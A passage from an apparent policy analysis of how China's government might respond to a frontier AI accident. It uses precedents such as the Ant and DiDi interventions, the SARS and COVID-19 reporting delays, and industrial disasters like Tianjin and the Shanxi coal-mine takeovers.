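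The precedents don't help much either. At Huoshenshan, the PLA ran a new public hospital for a couple of months, which is very different from seizing a private company's most valuable asset. Some press reports in early 2020 claimed that Chen Wei, a general and military virologist, had taken charge of the high-security laboratory at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but Beijing never confirmed this. If true, it would be the closest parallel, because the leadership would have sent a military scientist to run a civilian laboratory in a crisis. There is no public case of the PLA taking over a Chinese AI developer. The army can also buy AI from private companies or ask for access quietly, so it has less need to seize anything.

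Xi's purges of the high command make a military takeover even less likely. He removed a defence minister in 2023 and expelled a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission from the Party in October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who headed the joint staff. Of the seven men who formed the commission in 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the head of military discipline, remained. A leader who distrusts his generals this much would hesitate to give them the country's best AI models. The purges could also slow the army's ordinary support, because officers who fear an investigation may wait for written orders.

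### Levers over private companies

Beijing can control a company like Alibaba or DeepSeek without soldiers, by working through Party members already inside it. The Party's constitution requires a Party organisation wherever three or more members work, and the Company Law obliges companies to let it operate. In a private company, the Party committee usually has no formal vote on business decisions, but it gives officials a way to pass on instructions and learn what managers are doing, which could matter in the first hours of an incident.

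The state also holds small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund set up by the CAC, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A subsidiary of the same fund took 1% of an Alibaba media unit around the beginning of 2023. The state seems to use these stakes mainly to control news and video. A director would hear about a serious problem and could press for a shutdown, but one seat on a subsidiary's board doesn't give the state control of the laboratory that trains the parent company's models.

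Officials can also restrict people's travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel freely abroad. The Counter-Espionage Law lets the MSS bar citizens from leaving the country if their departure might harm national security. After an accident, such a ban would keep witnesses available and stop experts from taking what they know abroad. Chinese engineers would also find it harder to ask foreign colleagues for help.

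Regulators' strongest tool for controlling a company is an official review backed by the threat of ruining its business. Before the AI boom, they used it against Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment service Alipay, and DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company.

| | Ant Group | DiDi |
|---|---|---|
| What set off the intervention | A share sale worth at least $34 billion, due on 5 November 2020, and a speech by its founder Jack Ma criticising regulators | A share sale in New York on 30 June 2021, despite official worries about its data |
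| First action | Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next day | On 2 July the CAC's review office opened a cybersecurity review and stopped new registrations; an order to app stores followed on 4 July |
| Next steps | In April 2021 regulators told Ant to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision | On 16 July seven agencies, including the police and the MSS, sent staff into DiDi; it left the New York exchange in June 2022 |
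| Fine | 7.1 billion yuan (about $985 million), July 2023 | 8.0 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), July 2022 |
| Outcome | Ma gave up control in January 2023, and Ant stayed in private hands | New registrations resumed in January 2023, and DiDi stayed in private hands |

In both cases officials acted within days, without waiting for a court, but settling the matter took about 18 months for DiDi and 32 for Ant. Although both interventions are known for being harsh, existing customers could still book rides and make payments throughout. Both were binding restrictions, degree 3 on the scale of state control, and neither ended in state ownership.

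Beijing has gone further with insurers and banks. In February 2018 the insurance regulator took over the management of Anbang, a private insurer with large debts and foreign holdings, and kept control for two years, which was degree 4. But insurance law allowed the takeover, and the regulator had officials who knew how to run an insurer. The current AI rules contain no similar power, and few civil servants could run a frontier laboratory. The most likely arrangement after an AI accident is therefore closer to DiDi's, with an official team inside the company while its own engineers keep working.

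### Quick takeover or bargaining

On one reading, China could place frontier AI under a single command within days. Xi heads the Party, the security commission, the cyberspace commission and the army. The police and the MSS have already worked inside a technology company alongside the CAC. Companies rarely resist, and the law gives officials wide discretion to act first and justify it later.

The other reading starts from an older account of Chinese politics, usually called fragmented authoritarianism, in which policy results from bargaining between ministries and local governments even though one party rules. Bartley finds that the Party's treatment of strategic technologies as security matters increasingly challenges this account, as Beijing asserts more direct control over AI. Yet he calls the result a hybrid in which central coordination and local autonomy remain in tension. Asia Society's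 *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also treats fragmentation as a practical obstacle to talks on AI safety, which need institutions with enough authority to keep an agreement. Chen's request for better coordination between departments suggests that he doesn't think China has it yet.

The bargaining would probably be about money as much as safety. A province that has subsidised a local AI company would want the company operating again. The industry ministry would defend factories that depend on the company's models, while the Ministry of State Security might want the model withheld from the public but available to the state. A mild example of this split occurred in early 2026, when local governments adopted the OpenClaw agent while central regulators were restricting it.

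The Ant and DiDi cases suggest that both readings are partly right, because central authorities quickly imposed a halt and a long argument about terms followed. The response to an AI accident would most likely follow the same pattern, although the halt may come more slowly. The regulators who stopped Ant's share sale knew exactly what they were stopping. After an AI accident, officials might need days to find out which model was responsible and where it was running, and a powerful leading group would not know this any sooner than the ministries that report to it.

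The scope of the orders in the following weeks would be better evidence than the speed of the first order, since both readings allow for a quick halt. A unified takeover would produce one set of instructions under a named senior leader, covering training as well as public services and applying equally to companies in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen. If the agencies were bargaining, the CAC, the industry ministry and the police would issue separate notices covering different things, and favoured companies would soon get exemptions.

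The restart would be an even better test of whether one body is in command, because the urgency will have passed and each agency will have something to gain by withholding its consent. A body that can authorise a company to resume training is in command, but no single body is if the company must satisfy the CAC, the industry ministry and the MSS in turn. DiDi announced its return in January 2023 with the consent of the cybersecurity review office alone. This slightly supports the view that command is unified, but the office sits inside the CAC and acts for about a dozen agencies, which may have bargained in private.

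## SARS and COVID-19 as precedents for Chinese crisis response

Ministries and provinces were slow to inform China's leadership about the country's two worst epidemics of this century. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) began in southern China in late 2002, and COVID-19 appeared in the city of Wuhan in late 2019. In both cases, doctors noticed an unusual pneumonia well before the leadership acted in public. The leadership then moved within days and on an enormous scale each time.

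### SARS, November 2002 to June 2003

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, a city in Guangdong province, on 16 November 2002, according to *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*. On 2 January 2003 a team of experts went to Heyuan, another city in the province, and concluded that a virus was the cause. According to a chapter by Yanzhong Huang, a scholar of Chinese health politics, in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), experts from the province and the health ministry finished a report on 27 January. It was top secret, and for three days nobody authorized to open it was available. The province then sent a bulletin to its hospitals, where most of the staff had left for the Chinese New Year.

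The public found out through text messages, which spread rumours of a "deadly flu" through Guangzhou, the provincial capital, on 8 February. Three days later, provincial officials announced 305 cases and the city government claimed that the illness was under control. On 23 February the provincial propaganda office stopped further reporting, shortly before the national legislature met to install a new government.

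By early March SARS had reached Beijing, where city officials hid its extent from the Party leadership and the public. Fewsmith traces the official count in *China's Response to SARS*. On 2 April the State Council, relying on a health ministry briefing, declared the disease under effective control. The next day the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said Beijing had 12 cases. On 9 April his deputy, Ma Xiaowei, raised the figure to 22 and vouched for it. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital who knew of at least 120 cases in three military hospitals, contradicted both men the same day. Jiang had written to two television stations, which did nothing, and *Time* magazine published his account.

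On 17 April the Politburo Standing Committee warned officials not to delay or hide reports. On 20 April, 155 days after the first known case, the Party removed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing. The capital's official case count rose that day from 37 to 339. On 23 April the government set up a national headquarters under a vice-premier. By early May Beijing had put 18,000 people in quarantine, and by the end of the month the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials across the country. The World Health Organization (WHO) lifted its advice against travel to Beijing on 24 June.

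### COVID-19, December 2019 to February 2020

Nobody knows exactly when COVID-19 began. Chinese authorities date the first patient's symptoms to 8 December 2019, and other accounts put them as early as 17 November. The first alarm came on 27 December, when Zhang Jixian, a lung specialist in Wuhan, told her hospital about three members of one family with an unexplained pneumonia. The hospital then told the district's disease control centre. *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology by the US Congressional Research Service, sets out the following weeks almost hour by hour.

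On 30 December Wuhan's health commission sent two urgent notices to hospitals, and each leaked online within minutes. That evening Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned his former classmates about what he believed were SARS cases. He attached a laboratory result that another doctor, Ai Fen, had shared with colleagues. The result misidentified the new virus as SARS, a close relative. On 31 December the commission alerted Beijing and told the public about 27 cases. The WHO's headquarters learned of the outbreak from an online mailing list.

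The authorities then acted against people who had spoken about the cases. Police announced on 1 January that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours. Ai's hospital told her the next day not to discuss the cases even with her husband, and on 3 January police made Li sign a reprimand. Li caught the virus and died on 7 February, aged 33.

Wuhan's health commission published no updates during the city's annual political meetings, from 6 to 10 January. On 11 January it lowered its count from 59 cases to 41, and the figure stayed there while the province held its own meetings. Imperial College London estimated that 1,723 people in Wuhan had symptoms by 12 January.

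On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China. The next day National Health Commission head Ma Xiaowei, who had vouched for the false count in 2003, held a confidential teleconference with provincial officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020) describes a memo of the meeting obtained by the Associated Press. Ma called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS, said that transmission between people was possible and told the provinces to prepare for a pandemic. On 15 January the national disease control centre moved to its highest level of emergency response without announcing it. The same day, the head of its emergency section said on state television that the risk of sustained human transmission was low. Three days later, 40,000 households in one Wuhan neighbourhood held their annual New Year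 banquet.

On 20 January 2020, Zhong Nanshan, a doctor known for his work on SARS, confirmed on television that the new coronavirus was spreading between people, and Xi Jinping issued his first public instruction on it. At 10 a.m. on 23 January, Wuhan shut down its public transport and barred residents from leaving. About five million people had already left. The Party replaced the two heads of Hubei's provincial health commission on 11 February, and the Party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan on 13 February.

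| Interval | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First dated local alarm to first public case count | 40 days (2 January to 11 February 2003) | 4 days (27 to 31 December 2019) |
| First dated local alarm to open national mobilisation | 108 days (to 20 April) | 24 days (to 20 January 2020) |
| National health authorities involved to open mobilisation | 90 days (from 20 January) | 20 days (from 31 December) |
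| Open mobilisation to the next major step | 3 days (national headquarters) | 3 days (Wuhan lockdown) |
| Open mobilisation to the removal of senior officials | Same day | 22 to 24 days |

The 90 days run from the arrival of the health ministry's experts in Guangzhou. *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* dates Guangdong's report to Beijing to 8 February 2003, and counting from then gives 71 days. On either count, the central government's delay was much shorter in 2020, but COVID-19 spread more easily, so each day of delay did more harm. Modelling suggests that acting one week earlier could have cut cases by up to two-thirds, and two weeks earlier by 86%. Those estimates depend on officials ordering equally harsh measures on much thinner evidence.

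### Why the leadership learns late

A Chinese local official's career depends on superiors rather than voters. Officials are tempted to wait before reporting an outbreak because a report brings unwelcome attention and the outbreak might fade by itself. The temptation is strongest around big political meetings, which coincided with both epidemics. In his SARS chapter, Huang acknowledges that officials everywhere worry about panic and the local economy, but he argues that Chinese officials can deceive their superiors more easily because the press and citizens' groups can't check on them.

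Secrecy rules gave officials another reason to keep quiet. In 2003 any infectious disease was a state secret until the health ministry, or a body it authorised, announced it. In January 2020 Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, told state media that he could release information only with permission from higher authorities.

China's central government works from reports that have passed through several cautious officials. Zeng Guang, an epidemiologist who lectured the top leadership in April 2003, recalled in Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2013) that experts had no true SARS figure for Beijing, partly because some officials wanted to keep it secret. The health ministry couldn't force the city to cooperate. The army, which ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals, also withheld its figures from the ministry until mid-April.

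In both cases, news from outside this chain helped to break the deadlock. In 2003 the news came in Jiang's letter, and the WHO and the foreign press added pressure. In 2020 it came from the Thai case, followed by a warning from Yuen Kwok-yung, a Hong Kong microbiologist whose colleagues had found the virus spreading within a family in Shenzhen.

The top leaders then have to signal that the matter is urgent. The State Council's meeting of 2 April 2003 had little effect on lower officials, but the Standing Committee's meeting two weeks later mobilised the whole system. In 2020 the *People's Daily*, which officials read for signs of the leadership's priorities, did not mention the epidemic until 21 January.

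After such a signal, officials risk more by doing too little than by doing too much. In June 2003 Shanghai was still quarantining healthy travellers from Beijing for ten days. In 2020 the state sent more than 42,000 medical workers to Wuhan and sealed off housing blocks, villages and whole cities, at a speed few governments could have matched.

Punishing local officials is part of the mobilisation. It gets their attention but also gives the next official a stronger reason to hide bad news. During SARS, officials had to sign pledges that made them personally responsible for local cases, and when superiors demanded fewer cases, the reported numbers fell. *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* reports that for ten days in February 2020 the official death figures followed a simple mathematical formula. On 13 February, just before a new Party secretary arrived, Hubei began counting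 patients whom doctors had diagnosed by symptoms, and its case total rose 45% in a day. A shortage of tests was a legitimate reason for the change, though the timing is suspicious. Wuhan later added 1,290 deaths to its toll, raising it by half.

### Why the new reporting system did not prevent the delay

After SARS, China built a system to bypass these obstacles. From 2004, hospitals could enter cases on a website that the national disease control centre read directly. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* puts the cost at 730 million yuan, and by 2014 the system covered 98% of health facilities at county level and above. Hospitals had 24 hours to report a notifiable disease, according to *Beyond pilotitis*, an article on digital health projects. *Status and Challenges of Public Health Emergency Management in China* gives a limit of two hours for reporting a serious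 disease of unknown cause by telephone or fax.

The reporting system worked best for diseases already on its list. The government added COVID-19 only on 20 January 2020, as *Insights from the comparisons of SARS-CoV and COVID-19 outbreaks* notes. Until then, doctors had to use a category for pneumonia of unknown cause, and local health authorities decided which patients belonged in it. The authorities set strict criteria, including a link to the Wuhan seafood market where many of the first patients had worked. This excluded most people who had caught the virus from someone else, whose cases would have proved that it spread between people.

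Provincial officials also interfered with the reports. On 9 January, according to the Chinese magazine Caixin, they deleted two cases that a Wuhan hospital had entered. On 12 January they barred hospitals from reporting a new case until city and provincial experts had confirmed it and the provincial health commission had approved it. Huang finds that direct reporting stopped on 10 January and resumed on 24 January. The national centre's bulletins, which the Associated Press obtained, record no new cases from 5 to 17 January. The two accounts differ by a few days, and it is still uncertain whether Wuhan failed to send cases or Beijing failed to record them.

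*Early Warning of Infectious Diseases in Hospitals* points out that the network also lacked active alerts, so someone had to notice a pattern and decide that it mattered. The reforms gave hospitals a faster way to report to Beijing, but higher authorities still decided whether to tell the public.

*How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases* argues in partial defence that even the best warning systems can be slow with a new disease. Beijing heard about the outbreak through ordinary official channels four days after Zhang Jixian's report, but for the next two weeks it lacked an accurate idea of how far the virus had spread and how it was spreading. A website couldn't supply that while the people entering the data still answered to local officials.

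### Who concealed what in January 2020

Huang puts most of the blame on local officials. Besides restricting the case reports, they misled the experts whom Beijing sent to investigate. A team that arrived on 8 January did not learn that medical workers had caught the virus, and so found no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission. When Zhong's team visited on 19 January, doctors gave scripted answers until he discovered that one patient had infected 14 staff at a single hospital. Huang also notes that the Party dismissed officials in Hubei but none at national level. The dismissals are weaker evidence, because Beijing chose whom to punish and had an interest in blaming the province.

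The case against the central government begins before the teleconference. On 3 January the National Health Commission reportedly ordered laboratories not to publish anything about the disease and to hand over or destroy their samples. The national disease control centre had sequenced the virus by 7 January, and its own experts later gave the date as 3 January. It released the sequence only on 11 January, after a Shanghai team had published one. The Shanghai authorities closed that team's laboratory the next day, though the reason is unclear. Xi later said he had given instructions on the virus at a Standing Committee meeting on 7 January. State media reports of that meeting had not mentioned the outbreak.

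The teleconference is stronger evidence because it shows what national officials believed while they were reassuring the public. They then issued 63 pages of instructions that hospitals were not to post online. On the same day, ministries and provinces began a nationwide hygiene campaign that never mentioned the coronavirus, as *China’s Mid-January 2020 ‘Patriotic Health Campaign’* describes. Xi left for a state visit to Myanmar on 17 January and then toured Yunnan province until 20 January, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China’s COVID-19 Response*.

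Huang reads the teleconference differently. He quotes a milder remark by Ma that human-to-human transmission still needed close monitoring, and concludes that the commission did not understand what it was facing. But the Associated Press found that the notice published in February left out key details of the memo, so any account that relies on the public version will make Ma sound less worried than he was.

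Beijing's own explanation is scientific uncertainty. A government account in China Daily says the authorities informed the public right after experts established human-to-human transmission. The State Council Information Office's June 2020 white paper, *Fighting Covid-19*, describes the response up to 19 January 2020 as swift, and CGTN's *China's National Health Commission answers questions from press* (2025) repeats the claim that China was open and transparent.

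Some independent experts partly agree. Ray Yip, former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's China office, thought that the government had done the right things in private and that 20 January was not unreasonably late. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, warned that a false alarm can damage health officials' credibility. The investigators also made honest mistakes, looking for severe cases linked to the market and so missing milder ones elsewhere. The WHO, which depended largely on Chinese information, said on 14 January that there was no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission, though one of its experts said that day that limited transmission was possible.

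Uncertainty explains some caution in the first two weeks, but not why police punished doctors or why officials who privately expected a possible pandemic let the banquet go ahead. Most likely, local officials hid the scale of the outbreak until about 13 January, with some help from central secrecy rules, and national leaders then chose to keep quiet for six more days. The Associated Press estimates that more than 3,000 people caught the virus in those six days. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic for the WHO also found that both local and national health authorities in China could have acted more forcefully, according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*.

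### How long the emergency powers lasted

The SARS restrictions ended quickly because the disease disappeared. China discharged its last two patients on 16 August 2003, less than four months after the dismissals. The lasting changes were legal, including new rules on health emergencies in May 2003 and the Emergency Response Law of 2007.

On 20 January 2020 the Chinese government placed COVID-19 in the second class of infectious diseases but allowed the controls meant for the first, such as compulsory isolation and sealing off whole areas. Wuhan reopened on 8 April, after 76 days of lockdown, but the disease persisted and the controls stayed in place nationally for almost three years. Under the policy known as zero-COVID, officials tried to stop every chain of infection with mass testing, quarantine for arrivals, local lockdowns and phone codes that restricted where people could go. This kept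 deaths very low for the first two years, but the policy became harder to sustain against the more contagious Omicron variant. In spring 2022 Shanghai, a city of about 25 million people, spent two months in lockdown.

Some officials used the health code system for purposes other than disease control. In June 2022, authorities in Zhengzhou restricted the movements of more than 1,300 bank depositors by turning their health codes red, as people were travelling to the city to demand frozen savings. Five officials were later punished.

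China dismantled its zero-COVID policy within two months. On 11 November 2022 the government eased some of the rules. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people, many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for the deaths, and protests spread to several cities. On 7 December, 1,049 days after the Wuhan lockdown began, the National Health Commission dropped most compulsory testing and let people with mild infections stay at home. On 8 January 2023 it ended Class A controls, the strictest under China's infectious disease law. The protests probably hastened the decision, but the government had started easing the rules before they began, and Omicron was already escaping control.

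Information became scarce again as the virus spread. The National Health Commission stopped publishing daily case numbers on 25 December 2022. In mid-January 2023 it reported about 60,000 hospital deaths since 8 December. A later US study estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the first two months. The central government had locked down Wuhan three days after the public alarm, but nearly three years later it still had no orderly plan for lifting its controls.

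### The American delay

The United States was slow as well. The head of its disease control agency heard about the outbreak from his Chinese counterpart on 3 January 2020, and the health secretary briefed President Trump on 18 January. The agency announced the first American case on 21 January. Trump restricted travel from China at the end of the month but did not declare a national emergency until 13 March, 52 days after that announcement.

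American leaders had far better information by then, since China had publicly confirmed human-to-human transmission. Trump ignored warnings from his own staff and played down the danger, the disease control agency sent out faulty test kits, and the government failed to build up medical supplies. Power was also divided, with state governors rather than the president ordering most closures. Huang considers the American failure fundamentally different from China's systematic suppression of information, and adds that democracies can also mobilise quickly. When New York's governor appealed for medical volunteers, 40,000 people signed up within days, almost as many as the Chinese state had sent to Wuhan.

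## Industrial disasters in China and what the record predicts for AI

Beijing usually responds to industrial disasters much faster than it did to SARS or COVID-19, because nobody can hide an explosion or a train crash for long. The long-term consequences vary more, from a few prison sentences to the takeover of most of a province's coal mines.

### Four disasters

| Case | Deaths | Time to central intervention | Punishments | Lasting change in control |
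|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanlu milk, 2008 | At least 6 infants; about 300,000 fell ill | 42 days after the company told the city government | China executed two men in the supply chain and jailed Sanlu's chairwoman for life; the head of the national quality agency resigned | Food Safety Law of 2009; a state-owned rival bought Sanlu's main assets |
| Wenzhou train collision, July 2011 | 40 | Next day | The inquiry blamed 54 officials | The government abolished the railway ministry in 2013 but kept the state monopoly |
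| Tianjin explosions, August 2015 | 173, including 8 missing | Under six hours | The inquiry named 123 people, five of them at ministerial level | Tougher inspections, which partly lapsed within a year |
| Xiangshui chemical plant explosion, March 2019 | 78 | Next day | Courts sentenced 53 people, 15 of them public servants | The city announced the industrial park's closure; the province lost most of its chemical firms over several years |

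The state was unusually slow to respond to contaminated milk powder from Sanlu, a dairy company in the northern city of Shijiazhuang. Parents had been complaining about sick babies since December 2007. On 1 August 2008 tests confirmed that the powder contained melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk appear richer in protein. Sanlu told the city government the next day. The city, where Sanlu was a major employer, did not inform the province until 9 September, after the Beijing Olympics. By then Sanlu's New Zealand shareholder, Fonterra, had told the New Zealand government, which alerted Beijing. The State Council declared a top-level emergency on 13 September. The company and the city could keep the harm quiet for a while because it was scattered among families across the country.

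Each of the other three disasters happened at a single site and in public view. A vice-premier visited the Wenzhou site the day after the train crash, according to VOA's *Chinese Officials Address Public After Deadly Train Collision* (2011). Sixth Tone (2019) reported that the State Council had formed a team to investigate the Xiangshui disaster within a day. *Preventing the Preventable* (McGarry, Balsari and colleagues, 2017) reports that the minister of public security reached Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, by 5 a.m., five and a half hours after a warehouse full of chemicals exploded there.

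But the minister did not know what was burning. The explosion had destroyed the records of the warehouse company, Ruihai, and nobody else had an accurate inventory. A chemical company volunteered that it had stored 700 tons of sodium cyanide there. It took the authorities until 18 August, six days after the explosion, to estimate the total amount of highly toxic chemicals on the site at about 3,000 tons. Officials looking for every copy of a faulty AI model could have the same problem.

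Ruihai had also passed its safety checks on paper. One of its two founders was the son of the port's police chief, and both held their shares through other people. A consultancy claimed that 128 of 130 neighbours surveyed had supported the warehouse, but residents didn't remember any survey. There was similar fraud in the Xiangshui case, where courts sentenced 22 people from six agencies over false documents or certificates (China Daily, 2020). A rule that AI companies must pass an outside safety assessment would need assessors who are harder to corrupt.

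The government ordered nationwide inspections within two days of the Tianjin explosions. By the end of September, more than 10,000 companies had suspended production and the authorities had banned or closed 2,500. But McGarry and colleagues note that in July 2016 the environment ministry dropped a rule that Ruihai had broken, which required companies to tell the public about dangerous chemicals.

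Jiangsu province made a similar retreat after the Xiangshui explosion. It first proposed to cut the number of chemical companies in the province by 70%, to 1,000, but dropped the target from its final plan after industry lobbied against it, according to Caixin Global's *After Blast Jiangsu Waters Down Initial Plan to Shutter Thousands of Chemical* (2019). Stricter rules on safety and on building near the Yangtze still achieved much of the reduction, though more slowly. CHEManager's *Going Inland*, a trade press article, puts the number of companies below 1,000 after five years of tighter regulation, so the softened plan was a poor guide to what happened later.

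The official death toll from chemical accidents fell from 274 in 2019 to 178 in 2020 and 150 in 2021, China Daily reported. The 2019 figure includes the 78 people who died at Xiangshui, so the underlying improvement was smaller than it looks.

### The end of the railway ministry

High-speed rail is the closest of these industries to frontier AI, because the leadership treated it as proof of China's technological strength. Before the Wenzhou crash, the railway ministry both ran the trains and regulated them. The State Council removed two senior ministry officials from the investigation. The South China Morning Post's *Railways probe is 'unprecedented'* describes this as the first rail inquiry free of the ministry's influence. The final report blamed equipment flaws and poor management, and criticised the ministry for informing the public late, according to Shanghai Daily's *54 officials punished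 for deadly bullet train crash*.

In March 2013 the government abolished the railway ministry. A new state company took over running the trains, and a regulator under the transport ministry took over supervision. It is hard to say how much the crash contributed to this. The Party had removed the railway minister for corruption five months before it. The official explanation, quoted in Taipei Times (2013), was mainly about separating government from business. Yu (2013), in *Railway Sector in China*, adds that the industry and the army had resisted earlier reforms. The crash probably weakened that resistance. Yu also warned that the new company, an absolute monopoly, might become a smaller version of the old ministry.

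High-speed rail suffered a fairly modest setback. Officials cut train speeds and reviewed construction plans, and building slowed, partly because the ministry was short of money. Yang and Cao (2012), in *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?*, expected the long-term programme to survive, and it did. Trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 km/h in September 2017, six years after the limit had fallen to 300 km/h (UIC, *China*, 2017). By then China had the world's longest high-speed network, with more than 20,000 km of line.

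### The Shanxi coal mines

The largest transfer of control happened in Shanxi, the northern province that was China's biggest coal producer until 2008. It had thousands of small mines, many private, and a terrible safety record. In December 2007 an explosion in Hongdong county killed 105 miners. In September 2008 a dam holding waste from an iron mine collapsed and killed more than 270 people. The governor resigned, and the central government replaced him with Wang Jun, the head of the national work safety agency.

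The province then divided its coalfields among large mining companies, most of them state-owned, and gave each the exclusive right to take over the small mines in its area. Song (2009) reported that by November 2009 the number of mines had fallen from 2,598 to 1,053 and the number of coal companies from more than 2,000 to 130. Of the remaining mines, 198 were state-owned, 294 were private and 561 were joint-stock companies, according to Beijing Review (2009). Private investors remained, many of them as shareholders in mines that others ran.

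Officials said the purpose was safety. A provincial spokesman told China Daily (2009) that handing 70% of small mines to large state-owned ones would greatly reduce accidents. The argument has some force, because a large company can better afford gas monitors and trained engineers. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong workers' rights group, noted that the government blamed small mines for 70% of all coal-mining deaths.

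The mine owners saw the takeover as a seizure. Many came from Zhejiang, a province known for private business, and their supporters complained that state capital was advancing while private capital retreated. The historian Tim Wright describes a real concern about coal safety coming together with a wider growth of state power in the economy. He adds that many people saw the policy as renationalisation, although officials did not call it that. The disasters also made the takeover easier to defend, since the press could portray private owners as "black-hearted".

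Three facts suggest that safety was not the whole reason. First, state ownership did not guarantee safety. In February 2009 a gas explosion killed at least 74 miners at a large state group's mine in Gujiao. China Daily (2009) reported that state-owned producers in particular were mining more coal than their certified capacity allowed.

Second, national coal-mining deaths had already fallen from 6,027 in 2004 to 3,215 in 2008, before most of the mergers. They fell again to 2,631 in 2009. China Labour Bulletin's *Safety drive closed thousands of mines and cut toll by 18%* attributes that year's fall to a national safety campaign that shut many small mines. This supports closing dangerous mines, but is little evidence about who should own the others.

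The third is the design of the policy. Shanxi chose which companies would buy the small mines. It could have set a minimum size and strict safety standards, then let any company that met them buy. A critic whom Ng (2009) interviewed generally preferred state companies on safety grounds, but he complained that nobody had consulted the public, and he wanted independent unions that could hold any owner to account.

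Officials probably closed mines out of sincere concern for safety and also used the closures to choose the mines' new owners. On the five-step scale of state control, this was degree 4 for much of an industry, and Shanxi never returned to the old arrangement. In 2020 the province had 954 mines and planned to go below 900, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *All coal mines in Shanxi Province with an annual output of less* (2020).

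### Death ceilings

The fall in officially reported deaths calls for some caution, because officials had a strong personal interest in low numbers. In 2004 China began setting each province an annual "death ceiling", a limit on accidental deaths, and a leader whose province exceeded it could lose the chance of promotion. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the effects of this policy, and Fisman explains their work in the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017).

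Fisman and Wang divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so a result of 1 means the province exactly reached its limit. Accidents depend partly on luck, so if officials were reporting honestly, about as many provinces should land slightly above 1 as slightly below it. Instead, Fisman and Wang found a cluster at 1 and just below, then a sharp drop. There was no such drop in the figures for the first three quarters of the year, so the adjustment came in the last quarter.

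Fisman thinks officials found some way to adjust the count, perhaps by classifying a death differently, but he does not claim that they hid bodies. A more innocent possibility is that a province near its limit closed its mines for December, which would produce the same cluster and save some lives, at least temporarily. The study is good evidence that officials managed the numbers around the ceiling, but it can't show how much of the reported fall of about 45% between 2005 and 2012 was false.

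Mine owners also concealed deaths. China Labour Bulletin notes that the government itself admitted many mine deaths went unreported, because paying off a victim's family cost an owner less than having the mine closed.

AI incident figures would be easier to manipulate than death counts, since providers grade the severity of their own incidents under TC260's guide. If Beijing set provinces a ceiling on severe AI incidents, providers would probably grade many severe incidents as moderate.

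### How far the comparison holds

Local governments would very likely protect AI companies as they have protected industrial firms. Shijiazhuang protected Sanlu for the jobs it brought, and Hangzhou or Shenzhen has at least as much reason to protect a famous AI company. Officials would also have the same career incentives that led them to delay news of both epidemics. Beijing would still launch inspection campaigns, since they are easy to order and show that it is acting.

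Beijing should find AI companies easier to monitor than coal mines, though. It could not monitor 2,598 mines in one province, but it knows the half-dozen leading AI developers and can contact their managers directly. This makes it harder for a city government to shield a developer from central oversight. The advantage is smaller if the failure happens at a customer's site, because the hospitals, factories and banks that use AI are as numerous as chemical plants.

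Digital evidence should also help. An AI company normally keeps records of what its systems did, often on several machines, and its cloud supplier may have more. *Investigators Allege Cover-Up in Deadly Hebei Chemical Explosion* (Gao, 2019) reports that after a 2018 explosion killed 24 people in Hebei province, investigators drew on security-camera footage and accused staff of hiding evidence. But a company can delete logs before inspectors arrive, and few inspectors could interpret them without help from its engineers. The records would probably be more useful to the inquiry months later than to officials deciding what to switch off on the first day.

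The biggest difference from coal is that China wants to speed AI up. Shanxi could close a thousand small mines because bigger ones could dig the same coal, but China could not quickly replace one of its best AI laboratories. Shanxi also had state mining companies ready to take over, whereas the leading AI laboratories are private and no state company has a comparable record of building AI models. The railway case is therefore a better guide, although the state already owned the railways and did not need to seize them. A milder version of the Shanxi takeovers is still possible, in which state investors take large stakes in the laboratories and leave the engineers in place.

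Unlike the four disasters, an AI incident could plausibly be blamed on a foreign power, because the model might be American or a foreign attacker might have tampered with a Chinese one. Local officials and companies would have good reason to encourage that suspicion, to move the blame abroad. With the Ministry of State Security (MSS) involved, the public might never see the inquiry's findings.

### The bias towards scandals

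These cases are well known because they were scandals, so relying on them would overstate how often an accident leads to reform. China had 1,616 coal-mine accidents in 2009 and 232 chemical accidents in the first eight months of 2016, and hardly any of them changed who had control.

Less famous cases suggest that inquiries and punishments are routine in China, while reorganising an industry is exceptional. China Daily reported that after the Hebei explosion, the province revoked the company's licence and punished 40 people, including executives of its state-owned parent, ChemChina. After a fire in Anyang killed 42 people in 2022, China's State Council blamed the company's staff and found that local officials had failed in their duties. An explosion in Panjin killed 13 people in January 2023, and 48 officials were punished, some with only a formal talking-to (Zou, 2024, *Panjin officials punished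 after chemical plant explosion*). None of the three accidents is known to have led to the reorganisation of an industry.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out accidents that were completely concealed. The known cases therefore can't show how often concealment succeeds.

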